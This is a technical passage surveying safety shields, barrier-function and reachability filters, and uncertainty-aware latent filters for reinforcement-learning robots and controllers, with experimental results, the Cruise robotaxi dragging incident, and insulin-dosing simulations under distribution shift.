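The intervals come from the Clopper–Pearson method. When an event has never occurred in N trials, the lower limit is zero. If its true probability is u, the chance of seeing none is (1 − u)ᴺ. A two-sided 95% interval sets the upper limit where that chance falls to 2.5%:

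u = 1 − 0.025^(1/N)

With 100 trials the limit is about 3.6%, and with 1,000 it is about 0.37%. More data lower the limit but never bring it to zero, so, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out, the interval cannot prove that a transition is impossible, however many times it fails to appear.

Without other information, this would make a robust shield almost useless. Suppose the model has to allow for a 3.6% chance at every step that the robot jumps straight to an unsafe state. Over 20 steps, the worst-case chance of reaching an unsafe state is 52%, even if the robot only waits.

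The problem gets worse when engineers want 95% confidence in the whole model rather than in a single interval. One of the test environments has 225 states and five actions, so a model built without assumptions about the graph needs 225 × 225 × 5, or 253,125, intervals. Splitting the 5% chance of error equally among them raises the upper limit after 1,000 trials without an event from 0.37% to 1.6%.

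The usual solution is to assume a minimum probability for every possible transition. Suppose 100 trials of an action all had the same outcome. The lower limit on that outcome's probability is 96.4%, which leaves at most 3.6% for all other outcomes. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 5%, the shield can rule out any other outcome. With an assumed minimum of 1%, this takes 368 trials.

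The assumption that every possible outcome has some minimum probability is hard to justify for unanticipated hazards. If a skid happens on average once in 1,000 attempts, there is a 69% chance of seeing none in 368 trials. The shield would then treat skids as impossible, with apparent statistical support. Engineers can sometimes defend a minimum on physical grounds, for example in a machine with a few well-understood ways to fail. For a robot among shoppers, the minimum would be little more than a guess, and the trials could not test it.

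### Robust shields in simulation

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their method on six simulated tasks, two in media streaming, two in a gridworld and two in the game Pacman. In the basic streaming task, the agent had to keep a data buffer from emptying while using its fast download no more than 50 times in 100 steps. In the gridworld, it had to reach coloured regions without entering a bomb, although one move in ten did not go as intended. In Pacman, it collected coins while avoiding a ghost.

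The researchers compared a shield built with perfect knowledge of the environment, a shield built on point estimates, and two robust shields, one built from the transition graph and the other from only an assumed minimum probability. They varied the amount of data from 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state.

With small and moderate samples, the point-estimate shield often missed the required safety level, though it tended to earn high rewards. Both robust shields met the requirement whenever the researchers could build them. These shields earned less when data were scarce, but their results approached those of the shield built with perfect knowledge as the samples grew. With the smallest samples, the intervals were sometimes too wide for any robust shield to meet the requirement, as in a version of Pacman with slippery movement.

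These results fit the theory, but the tests were not demanding. Four of the six tasks required the agent to obey its rule with only 50% probability. The basic Pacman task required 95% and one gridworld task 99%. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, repeated for three random seeds. A policy that breaks the rule in one episode out of ten has about a 21% chance of completing 15 episodes without breaking it. For strict thresholds, the proof is therefore better evidence than the experiments, but it depends on the assumptions about the graph.

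The data came from a simulator that could try any action in any state. Sampling each action 1,000 times in each state of the 225-state gridworld takes 1.1 million trial moves, including moves into bombs. A robot in a shopping centre could not collect data this way without causing the accidents the shield is meant to prevent.

### Learning probabilities during training

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this separate round of data collection. Their agent is given the transition graph and a set of safe states, but not the transition probabilities. It estimates these from its own experience and, in the standard setting, rebuilds the shield every 1,000 episodes.

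If an action has a 10% to 30% chance of leading to an unsafe state and the limit is 20%, a robust shield uses the upper end of the interval and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower end and allows it. A robust shield can block safe actions just because they are unfamiliar, and the agent then never collects the data that would show they are safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of steps and choose at random from all actions. This helps the agent find better routes, but the shield no longer strictly protects it during training.

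In five simulated environments, the standard version aimed for at most a 5% risk over the next 100 steps. In one, the agent has to pass a gravity well without crashing into it. The final policy was unsafe in about 4% of episodes, compared with 99% without a shield, but it averaged 8.3 points instead of 30.4. A shield given the true probabilities was about as safe and scored 19.9, so uncertainty about the model caused much of the lost reward.

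How far ahead the shield looks, its horizon, can matter just as much. In another environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one where the danger comes later. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, the final policy took the dangerous road and was unsafe in 40% of episodes. With a horizon of at least 100 steps, the final policy took the safe road every time.

More caution did not always make the agent safer. In an aircraft task, the final policy under the standard robust shield was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent found an imperfect route early and gathered a lot of data about it. This data narrowed the intervals for the route, which made it look safer than alternatives the agent had hardly tried, so the shield kept the agent on it. Optimistic shields allowed more exploration.

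Engineers can also build a shield without a known graph. Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (*Automata Learning meets Shielding*, 2022) build the model from recorded runs by merging states whose later behaviour looks statistically similar. Their first shield allows every action because it has no data, so the agent has to make some unsafe moves before the shield can block such moves.

| Shield | Supplied in advance | Estimated from data |
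|---|---|---|
| Alshiekh and colleagues | Safety rules and possible transitions | Nothing |
| Brorholt and colleagues | Safe states and possible transitions | Probabilities |
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, unknown graph | Safety rules, states and a minimum probability | Transitions and their probabilities |
| Tappler and colleagues | Safety rules and safety-relevant observations | States, transitions and their probabilities |

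All four methods need someone to define what counts as unsafe. Better data can correct a mismodelled hazard but can't reveal one that was left out. If the rules omitted broken glass, engineers would have to add it and compute a new shield. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also computes a new shield after repairing a specification.

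A robust shield may protect the glass for a while by accident. If the robot has little data about the floor near the display, the shield may block route B just because it is unfamiliar. Each trip past the display adds evidence that route B doesn't lead to wet floor. The intervals narrow and the shield opens the route, even if the robot broke a pane on every trip.

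## Action filters for continuous control and unfamiliar situations

A shield built from temporal logic works through a finite list of states. A robot's position and speed vary continuously, and a list fine enough to describe them soon becomes too long to search. Control engineers instead use a function that gives each state a number, positive where the robot is safe and negative where it is not. An action filter calculates how a proposed action would change that number and overrides the action if the number would fall too far.

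Like a shield, an action filter can prevent a first accident, but it needs a definition of what counts as an accident. Some recent filters also block actions whose results a learned model cannot predict reliably, which gives them some chance of preventing accidents from hazards nobody listed.

### Barrier functions

Imagine the delivery robot driving straight at a wall. Its distance from the wall is p metres, its speed is v, and its brakes can reduce that speed by at most b, here 2 metres per second every second. The failure set is the set of states the filter must keep the robot out of, in this case every state with p below zero. A fast robot needs more room than a slow one, so engineers subtract the stopping distance from p:

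h = p − v²/(2b)

This is the room the robot would have left after an emergency stop. A control barrier function is a function like h with a limit on how fast it may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left side is the rate at which h changes under the proposed control, and α is a positive constant that the designers choose. The robot may use up its margin quickly while h is large, but the permitted rate of decrease shrinks to zero along with h, so h never becomes negative. A system that starts in the safe set therefore stays in it, a property that Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) call forward invariance in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*. They impose the condition through a quadratic program, an optimisation that runs while the machine is moving. In a filter, the program finds the permitted control closest to the proposed one.

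The condition limits the robot's acceleration to at most b(αh/v − 1). The table gives this limit for a speed of 2 metres per second and an α of 1 per second. A negative limit means the robot must brake.

| Distance to wall (m) | Margin h (m) | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 |

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that the filter needs a function whose rate of change depends on the control. Distance alone would not work here, because its rate of change is −v however hard the robot brakes at that instant.

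The filter also depends on the value of b. If a wet floor halves the braking power, a robot 1 metre from the wall at this speed needs 2 metres to stop. If engineers tell the program about the weaker brakes but leave h unchanged, the program has no solution, because it needs a deceleration of at least 2 and the brakes can provide no more than 1. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study this kind of conflict between safety and actuator limits in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*. For linear systems, they give tests that engineers can run in advance to find out where such conflicts can occur.

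### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

In the braking example, a simple formula gives the stopping distance. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates the safety margin for systems where no one can guess such a formula. It starts from a margin function ℓ(s), which is negative when state s is in the failure set. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) gives the standard equation for the safety value V:

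V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max V(f(s, a)) }

Here f(s, a) is the state that follows action a, and the maximum runs over all available actions. V(s) is the smallest margin the system will have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. A negative value means failure is unavoidable.

To test a proposed action, the filter predicts the next state and allows the action if V at that state is above a small threshold δ. Otherwise it substitutes the action that leads to the highest V.

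For the robot, ℓ is the distance to the wall, the safest action is full braking, and V equals h. Suppose δ is 0.1, the robot is 2 metres from the wall, and it proposes to continue at 2 metres per second for another half second. That would leave it 1 metre away with V at zero, so the filter brakes fully. The barrier filter would have started slowing the robot gently once it came within 3 metres.

Engineers can compute V on a grid when there are only a few variables. With 100 values for each variable, three variables need a million grid points and six need a trillion. For larger problems, researchers approximate V with reinforcement learning.

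### An obstacle missing from the failure set

A glass panel now stands 2 metres in front of the wall but is left out of the failure set. When the robot is 3 metres from the wall, the panel is 1 metre ahead. Keeping its speed for half a second would bring the robot to the panel with V at 1, well above the threshold, so the reachability filter allows it. The robot hits the glass at 2 metres per second with a calculated margin of 1 metre. The barrier filter slows the robot only to about 1.8 metres per second.

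If the engineers had listed the panel, V would have been zero a metre before the glass, and the filter would have started braking earlier. Steering could make the omission more dangerous, because a fallback that maximises distance from listed obstacles may swerve away from a wall and into an unlisted display.

### Filters learned from camera images

Spills and toppling blocks are hard to describe with distances and speeds. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) therefore carries out the reachability calculation inside a world model, which compresses camera images into a latent state. A classifier trained on labelled examples supplies the margin ℓ. A simulated driving test used 250 starting states from which an exact controller could stay safe. The image-based filter's fallback policy stayed safe from 240 of them, compared with 246 for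 a version with access to the car's true state.

Designers no longer have to write the failure set as an equation, but people still have to record and label examples of failure. The model's mistakes also cause mistakes in the filter. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which the training data never show a car entering a dangerous rectangle. When the model predicts a path into the rectangle, it predicts that the car will suddenly jump to a safe place, so the filter would rate the dangerous path as safe.

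### How UNISafe detects unfamiliar transitions

Seo and colleagues' filter, UNISafe, adds unfamiliar transitions to the failure set. After training the world model, the researchers train an ensemble of five or ten smaller networks to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. The networks learn from the same data but start with different random weights. They tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree where data are scarce. UNISafe combines this disagreement with the classifier's margin:

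margin = min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

Here z is the latent state, u is the disagreement about the transition that led to it, ε is a threshold and κ is a positive scaling factor. The margin is negative if the classifier detects a known failure or if disagreement exceeds the threshold.

The reachability calculation uses this combined margin, so V is also lower in states from which the robot could no longer avoid an unfamiliar transition. The fallback policy therefore learns to steer back towards familiar transitions, whereas a detector alone would only raise an alarm.

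Predictions can also be uncertain because the outcome is random, so UNISafe separates disagreement from noise:

u = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. For example, two networks might predict whether a block will fall left or right. If both give even odds, so does their average, and u is zero. If one gives left a probability of 1 and the other gives right a probability of 1, the average still gives even odds, but each prediction has zero entropy, so u is log 2, or about 0.69.

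The total uncertainty is the same in both cases, but only the second suggests missing data. A block-handling robot often faces noisy but familiar outcomes, and a filter that rejected every action with such outcomes would stop it from working.

### What the calibrated threshold guarantees

Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal prediction, a statistical method that derives a threshold from held-out examples. For the block-handling task, they held out 100 recordings from the same source as the training data and calculated the 95th percentile of each recording's disagreement scores. They used the 96th lowest of these 100 values as the threshold. For a new recording from the same source, there is at least a 95% chance that 95% or more of its transitions will be within the threshold.

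This limits false alarms in familiar conditions but not missed hazards, because the calibration recordings contain only familiar transitions. A dangerous new transition can score below ε without violating the guarantee. Seo and colleagues also acknowledge that predictions can be wrong on familiar transitions, and that the guarantee covers the detector but not the whole filter.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, calibrate on recorded hazards instead. Their threshold limits the probability of accepting a new hazardous action, and a limit of 5% requires at least 19 recorded hazards. This guarantee is closer to what a safety engineer wants, but it holds only if the new hazard comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones, which an unlisted kind of harm would not.

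### Tests with a car, blocks and a Jenga tower

The test that comes closest to an omitted hazard used a simulated car with a constant speed. Its 1,000 training runs never entered the failure region, so UNISafe had to rely entirely on disagreement. Judged against the exact answer, UNISafe correctly classified 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones. Its fallback policy stayed safe in 97% of runs from random safe starts. With the threshold raised by 0.3, however, the filter recognised only 43% of unsafe states.

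These good results come from the ideal case for the method, because the dangerous region was also the region missing from the data. In a second car test, with an obstacle in the centre of the map, the area beyond the map was unfamiliar but harmless. The researchers used the car's true position to switch off the unfamiliarity penalty there, which a real robot's designers could do only if they already knew which unfamiliar places were safe. The fallback policy then stayed safe from 82% of 181 difficult starts, compared with 63% for a filter trained only on known failures. Across all safe starts, the two were almost equal, at 97% and 98%.

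In the block-plucking test, a simulated robot arm had to remove the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The world model learned from 3,000 recordings, including failures. The researchers tested each filter from 1,000 random starts.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
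| Known failures and disagreement (UNISafe) | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Known failures and total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Adding disagreement to the filter reduced failures by a third compared with using known failures alone. The variant that did not separate disagreement from noise failed slightly less often, but it left 28% of runs unfinished and succeeded less often than the robot with no filter. A 20% failure rate is still far too high for a robot working near people.

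Another version learned only from successful runs and treated every failure as unfamiliar. It failed in 28% of runs, only slightly fewer than the filter that used known failures alone. On this task, detecting unfamiliar situations worked much better alongside labelled failures than in place of them.

The last test used a real robot arm to remove blocks from a Jenga tower. The 720 training recordings included 90 failures. When a person steered the arm, UNISafe allowed careful tilting and pulling but intervened when movements were erratic. The researchers also replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made the tower collapse, and UNISafe prevented more collapses than the filter that accounted only for known failures.

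In both block tests, people had already labelled the harm, a falling block or a collapsing tower, but the way the robot might cause it was new. The results are therefore mainly evidence about unfamiliar causes of a labelled harm. Only the first car test removed the harm itself from the data.

### Harmless novelty

A filter that treats everything unfamiliar as unsafe will block useful actions. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) criticises UNISafe for this, because it can keep a system out of new regions that are safe.

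In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) observed the problem on a simulated arm that had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. They created mismatches between the world model and its surroundings by changing the model's time step or delaying its camera images. UNISafe had the lowest failure rate of the filters they compared, but it often left the task unfinished. It repeatedly classified the situation as unfamiliar and handed control to the fallback policy until the robot stalled.

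*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter trained to avoid both failures and regions where the model's predictions are uncertain. As the agent collects more data, the model improves and the filter allows more actions. In simulations of walking and of balancing a pole on a cart, the method reduced failures by two orders of magnitude compared with established safe learning methods.

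But greater familiarity does not make a place safer. Like a robust shield, the filter would allow route B after enough recorded trips past the glass display, even if the robot broke a pane every time, unless someone labelled the breakage as a failure.

### Hazards that look familiar

Other hazards never look unfamiliar. Cao and Bansal trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's disagreement score was about the same inside the zone as outside, and the car hit an obstacle. The networks had all learned from the same data, so they agreed on the wrong prediction.

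Longer predictions can also hide errors. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied a common type of world model on four simulated movement tasks. Predictions that started from unfamiliar states tended to drift back towards well-known regions. Disagreement then fell even as the predictions moved further from what would really happen. The paper describes its evidence for the drift itself as qualitative, but the finding matches the earlier example of the car that jumped to safety. This drift is a particular problem for reachability, which depends on predicting many steps ahead.

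Sometimes a filter's sensors don't capture the information it needs. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot hold a pan of wax over a hotplate and lift it before the wax passed 72°C. A filter that used only an ordinary camera failed to prevent overheating 85% of the time. A filter that also used an infrared camera prevented it in all 20 trials. In a second task, a robot poured from an opaque bottle that held rice. The camera-only model rated a spill as unlikely for more than half of the movements that caused one, while a model with touch sensing made this mistake only once.

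Mootz and colleagues describe more generally how missing information can make a filter refuse safe actions. They group similar latent states and actions into cells and consider filters that make one decision for each cell. If 30 of 100 safe transitions share cells with unsafe ones, such a filter has to refuse at least those 30 to block every recorded hazard. In their simulated navigation task, a separate image encoder trained only to recognise safety reduced this overlap, and its filter refused the fewest safe actions of the three designs they compared. Such an encoder can recover details that the world model discarded only if the sensors recorded them.

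### Later filters that use prediction errors

Several recent methods are meant to address these problems. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) keeps UNISafe's uncertainty margin and adds modelled disturbances, so that training covers a range of plausible next states. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) uses an ensemble to predict the range of states an action could lead to over several steps. It made exploration safer than earlier neural-network predictive safety filters did.

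Huriot and colleagues adjust the filter's threshold during operation. After each action, they compare the safety value the filter predicted with an updated estimate that uses the next observation. If the prediction was too optimistic, the filter becomes more cautious. Cao and Bansal found that this did not help in the slippery zone, because both estimates came from the same faulty model and so remained consistent.

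The paper's own method compares the latent state the model predicted with the one it infers from the next camera image. Recent prediction errors determine the size of a region around the next predicted state, and the filter uses the lowest safety value in that region. When the car entered the slippery zone, the error rose sharply and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle.

They also tested the method on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the model received delayed images, the best of the older filters rescued only half as many failing runs as the new one. UNISafe did well when the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, because it flagged that movement as unfamiliar.

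Prediction error is a better warning sign than disagreement when the model is wrong in a consistent way. But the filter can react only after it detects an error, which may be too late if the first error is the accident. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method is reactive and has no formal safety guarantee. The method also leaves the failure set unchanged, so if broken glass isn't in that set, correctly predicting it won't trigger an intervention.

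### When the fallback causes harm

Blocking an action helps only if the replacement is safer. Mootz and colleagues prove that a backup policy keeps a system recoverable if it can bring the system to a failure-free region and keep it there. Someone must know that such a region exists, and the robot must be able to reach it from its actual state. Huriot and colleagues state that their method does not certify the fallback policy as safe.

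Seo and colleagues warn that their filter can behave unpredictably, or make matters worse, if it starts in an unfamiliar state. They therefore propose that the robot halt and ask for human help if the fallback action would also cause too much disagreement. In the Jenga task, the robot continued after a modest change in block colour but halted when the images differed greatly from its training data. Halting works well in this task, but a delivery robot that halts on a pedestrian crossing may create a new danger.

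A prewritten fallback can injure someone, as happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. According to the engineering firm Exponent's reconstruction, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, the taxi hit the woman at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped less than two seconds later. It then moved off and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

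The second movement was a fallback, which Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) describes as part of a response designed to minimise safety risks after a collision. Depending on the collision, the car would either stay where it was or pull over out of traffic. The woman was low in front of the car and mostly hidden from its laser sensors, and the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane, but a map error kept the software from accepting that position as a stopping place.

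Cruise's system was a set of prewritten collision responses, not a formal filter with a barrier function or a safety value. Like such a filter, though, it assumed that the fallback would be safe in the car's actual situation. A rule to halt when uncertain might not have helped, because the software had produced a definite but wrong answer.

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) notes that the car began moving again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped, before remote staff had connected. He argues that it should have waited for their approval. He also points out that "minimal risk condition", the industry's name for the goal of such a manoeuvre, means only a stable stop and does not guarantee the lowest risk.

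The car eventually stopped because its software responded to a more general signal, a mismatch in wheel speeds caused by the woman's body resisting the car's motion. The software never recognised that a person was underneath, although her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. According to Koopman, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet if the software had not responded to the mismatch.

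Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and developed an update that would have kept the car stationary in this collision. Staying still is right when someone is trapped under the car, but it could be disastrous on a railway crossing.

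## Comparisons when conditions change after training

Researchers who compare safety methods under changed conditions nearly always change only how the environment behaves and keep the list of hazards the same.

### Listed hazards in unchanged conditions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia et al., 2026) compares a reward penalty, a Lagrangian constraint and a shield on the same hazards. The agent crosses a simulated street grid to reach a goal. Half of the episodes take place at school time, when pedestrians block the shortest route. One map adds a military zone that is always off limits. On the other, the agent has a 30% chance at each step of repeating its last move whatever it chooses, so it may fail to stop in time.

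One shield rates whole manoeuvres, such as driving to the next junction. It multiplies the safety probabilities of the steps, so the rating reflects accumulated risk that a shield checking one step at a time can miss. The shield then makes the agent less likely to choose manoeuvres with low ratings. A neural network learns the ratings from experience, so designers do not have to supply a model of the environment.

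The shielded agents violated the rules less often than all the other agents on both maps. On the map with the military zone, a shielded agent that learned its ratings during training had 83% fewer violations than an agent with a Lagrange multiplier. When the network learned the ratings before training, violations were close to zero. But the researchers assumed that the rules were correct and the sensors free of noise, and a hazard missing from the rules would not lower any rating.

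Other tests also favour shields over penalties when the rules are right. Pranger and Könighofer subtracted a point from an unshielded agent's reward whenever it slipped into lava. The agent ended up with a reasonable reward but kept slipping in throughout training, while shielded agents rarely did. In the experiments by Brorholt and colleagues, the unshielded agent that was unsafe in 99% of episodes near a gravity well had also trained with a penalty for safety violations.

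A shield's advantage may last only while the shield is on. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an experiment with a game between rival snakes, in which the researchers removed the shield after training. Agents trained without a shield then had fewer violations than agents trained with one, presumably because they had learned some caution from their own collisions.

*HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that learn from images, compared penalties with constraints and got results similar to those from CRAX. A fixed penalty did not guarantee that the agent would stay within the cost limit. The standard multiplier stayed close to the limit but often earned the lowest reward. A multiplier with the extra control terms proposed by Stooke and colleagues met the limits consistently and usually did best overall.

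### A diabetes controller with new patients

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested constrained policies on patients who were not used in training. In their simulator, an agent can recommend insulin and a meal every five minutes. Insulin lowers blood glucose after a delay, and food raises it. Patients differ in how strongly they respond, and the agent cannot observe those differences directly.

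The simulator covers type 1 diabetes, type 2 with an insulin pump and type 2 without a pump, each for children, adolescents and adults. In each of the nine groups, the researchers trained eight algorithms on a single patient, then tested the policies on nine other patients for seven simulated days with no further learning.

They used two main measures. Time in range is the percentage of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The risk index is the average over time of

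10 × f(G)², with f(G) = 1.509 × ((ln G)^1.084 − 5.381)

where G is the glucose level. The risk is zero at about 112 mg/dL and about 7.7 at either end of the range. It reaches 18 at 54 mg/dL, which is 16 below the range, but on the high side only at about 232, which is 52 above it. This reflects the greater immediate danger of low glucose.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
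|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

PPO-Lag, which is PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, had a time in range 10 percentage points lower on new patients than on its training patient. Six other algorithms lost between 8 and 13 points. All seven had met the researchers' safety requirements on the training patient (a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5), but none met either requirement on the new patients. PCPO did not get worse, but only because it had never learned to control its training patient.

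How an algorithm enforced its cost limit made little difference. The first five algorithms in the table use a multiplier, while CPO and CRPO do not, and their losses were similar. A policy can stay within the cost limit for one patient without having learned anything about how another patient responds to the same dose. Training on a single patient makes the test severe, and training on a more varied group would probably narrow the gap. Kwon and colleagues chose one patient because real patient data are scarce.

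### Forecasts compared with fixed rules

The researchers then added a predictive shield to the trained policies. The shield uses a learned model to forecast a patient's glucose up to two hours ahead. The model combines several basic patterns of glucose change, weighted to fit that patient's data, so the forecast can adapt to a new patient without changing the policy.

The shield takes the insulin doses that the policy is most likely to choose and pairs each with every meal size. It sharply lowers the probability of any combination forecast to take glucose below 80 mg/dL or above an upper limit. If glucose is already below 60, a fixed rule pushes the agent towards emergency carbohydrates and away from insulin. The shield switches the forecasts off between 60 and 80, because small amounts of noise in that range caused repeated, unnecessary corrections.

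| Diabetes type | Gain for PPO-Lag (points of time in range) | Gain for CPO | Range across all eight algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 8.1 | 4.7 | −0.2 to 8.1 |
| Type 2 with pump | 14.2 | 13.5 | 2.0 to 14.2 |
| Type 2 without pump | 4.5 | 5.2 | 0.7 to 11.8 |

These gains are better evidence for the shield than its formal guarantee is. Kwon and colleagues proved that an allowed action keeps glucose above 70 mg/dL with high probability if the forecast rarely overestimates glucose by more than 10 mg/dL. But on an unseen test set, the average forecast error ranged from 8 to 30 mg/dL across nine groups and exceeded 10 in five of them.

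The researchers also tested a shield with fixed rules, similar to the safety features of commercial insulin pumps. When glucose is below 70 mg/dL, the shield forces the patient to eat and blocks insulin. It also blocks insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling. Above 250, it forces a dose of insulin unless 2 units or more are still active. The table shows the results for PPO-Lag on new type 1 patients. These come from a more detailed dataset, whose averages differ slightly from those above.

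| Measure | No shield | Fixed rules | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 78.7% | 73.2% | 85.8% |
| Low-glucose events | 13.3% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| High-glucose events | 2.0% | 14.2% | 2.4% |
| Risk index | 5.5 | 9.4 | 3.9 |

The fixed rules reacted to the current reading and did not account for the delay before insulin takes effect. A forced dose could push glucose too low, triggering a forced meal that raised it again. This resembles displacement, except that the researchers measured both harms. The fixed rules would have looked slightly better than the forecasts if they had counted only low-glucose events.

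The predictive shield changed PCPO's time in range by only −0.1 to 2.9 percentage points. It adjusts the probabilities of actions the policy already favours, so it can't help much when most of those actions are bad. Fixed rules can override such a policy completely. In type 2 patients without a pump, they raised PCPO's time in range from 43% to 47%, compared with 45% for the predictive shield.

Forecasting is also slow. Evaluating PPO-Lag took 434 seconds with the predictive shield, 32 with fixed rules and 11 without a shield. This delay matters less for a system that makes a decision every five minutes than for a moving robot.

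In another test, simulated patients followed only half of the recommendations. PPO-Lag with the predictive shield still kept patients in range 81% of the time, compared with 84% when they followed every recommendation. However, the researchers reported the best-scoring shield setting for each level of compliance, which probably makes the result look better than it should.

Kwon and colleagues warn that unannounced meals or acute stress may invalidate the forecasts. The main tests avoid part of this problem because the agent and the forecasting model both receive the time and size of the next scheduled meal. All the tests were in simulation.

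### Robots with hidden changes in physics

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) had earlier tried a similar approach with simulated robots in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*. A simple robot and a car each had four tasks: reaching a goal, pressing a button, pushing an object and driving in circles. Gravity and properties such as friction and mass changed between episodes. The agent incurred a cost of 1 whenever it came too close to an obstacle or left a permitted region.

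Their method fits a model of the robot's motion to its recent movements. The shield tries several possible actions and predicts the robot's distance from the nearest obstacle after each one. An action passes if that distance exceeds

d + 2Γ

where d is the required distance and Γ is a bound on recent prediction errors. The bound counts twice because the model may misplace both the robot and the obstacle. With d at 0.20 metres and Γ at 0.05, the predicted distance must exceed 0.30. If predictions worsen and Γ doubles, it must exceed 0.40. If no action passes, the shield picks the one with the best safety score.

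The researchers also added a training penalty for actions with high predicted costs. They compared their method, which had to infer the physical parameters, with constrained algorithms that received the true values. The table covers the end of training for PPO-Lag, with the penalty weight at 1 and ten sampled actions per step. A violation rate of 3% means the robot was in violation for 3% of its time steps.

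| Task | Violations, PPO-Lag | Violations, penalty added | Violations, penalty and shield added | Reward, PPO-Lag | Reward, penalty and shield added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot, goal | 3.4% | 2.8% | 2.9% | 18.2 | 18.4 |
| Simple robot, button | 2.9% | 2.4% | 2.9% | 10.8 | 10.2 |
| Simple robot, push | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Simple robot, circle | 13.4% | 2.2% | 2.4% | 30.9 | 27.3 |
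| Car, goal | 3.4% | 3.6% | 3.8% | 15.9 | 16.9 |
| Car, button | 3.6% | 3.8% | 3.4% | 8.6 | 7.6 |
| Car, push | 1.1% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Car, circle | 2.6% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 11.5 | 10.2 |

The full method reduced violations substantially on the two circle tasks and changed them much less on the others. Adding the shield to the penalty lowered the violation rate further on only two of the eight tasks. Each figure comes from three training runs, so many of the smaller differences may be noise. Sampling more actions did not consistently help, which the researchers attribute to randomness in the sampling and errors in the motion model.

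The trained policies were then tested with physical parameters mostly outside the training range, and with extra obstacles on most tasks. In these tests, the full method, now using a different learning algorithm (TRPO), came close to the best balance of reward and safety on every task. The standard multiplier methods earned high rewards but had many violations, while CPO had few violations but earned little reward.

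Varying physics still hurt the other algorithms' performance when they were given the true parameters. Kwon and colleagues tested this in a separate experiment that compared training six constrained algorithms under fixed and varying physics. With varying physics, the simple robot's average return fell from 25.9 to 16.5 and its safety cost rose from 18.0 to 38.4.

In both the diabetes and the robot experiments, the designers had listed the harm and could measure it. A new patient responded differently to insulin, but the cost function and the shield's rules still covered low glucose. The extra obstacles were of a kind the robots already had to avoid. The experiments therefore support using a shield that updates its predictions when a listed hazard was modelled wrongly. They provide no evidence about hazards the designers left out, such as an infection where the insulin pump enters the skin,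 which even a perfect glucose forecast would not reveal.

### An experiment that withholds a hazard

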